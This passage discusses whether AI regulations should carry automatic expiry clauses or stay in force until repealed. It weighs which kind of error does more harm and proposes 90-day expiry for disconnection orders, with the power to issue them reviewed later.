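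A repeal clause goes further than a review, because the rule lapses unless somebody renews it. Being able to drop a mistaken rule makes it less risky to act early, but an automatic end date can also remove good rules. Suppose a divided legislature deals with only 30% of the rules that need its attention. Automatic end dates would then remove 70% of the good rules, while 70% of the bad ones would survive if rules lasted until somebody repealed them.

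Whether a rule should lapse or continue by default depends on which mistake would do more harm. A reporting duty does little harm if it stays in force after it is no longer needed, so it can remain until somebody repeals it. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably want a broad restriction to lapse unless its supporters could justify it again, while Lifland would fear that it might lapse just as the models became dangerous. The legislature could make each disconnection order expire after 90 days unless the official publishes evidence for extending it, and leave the power to issue such orders in place until the next review.
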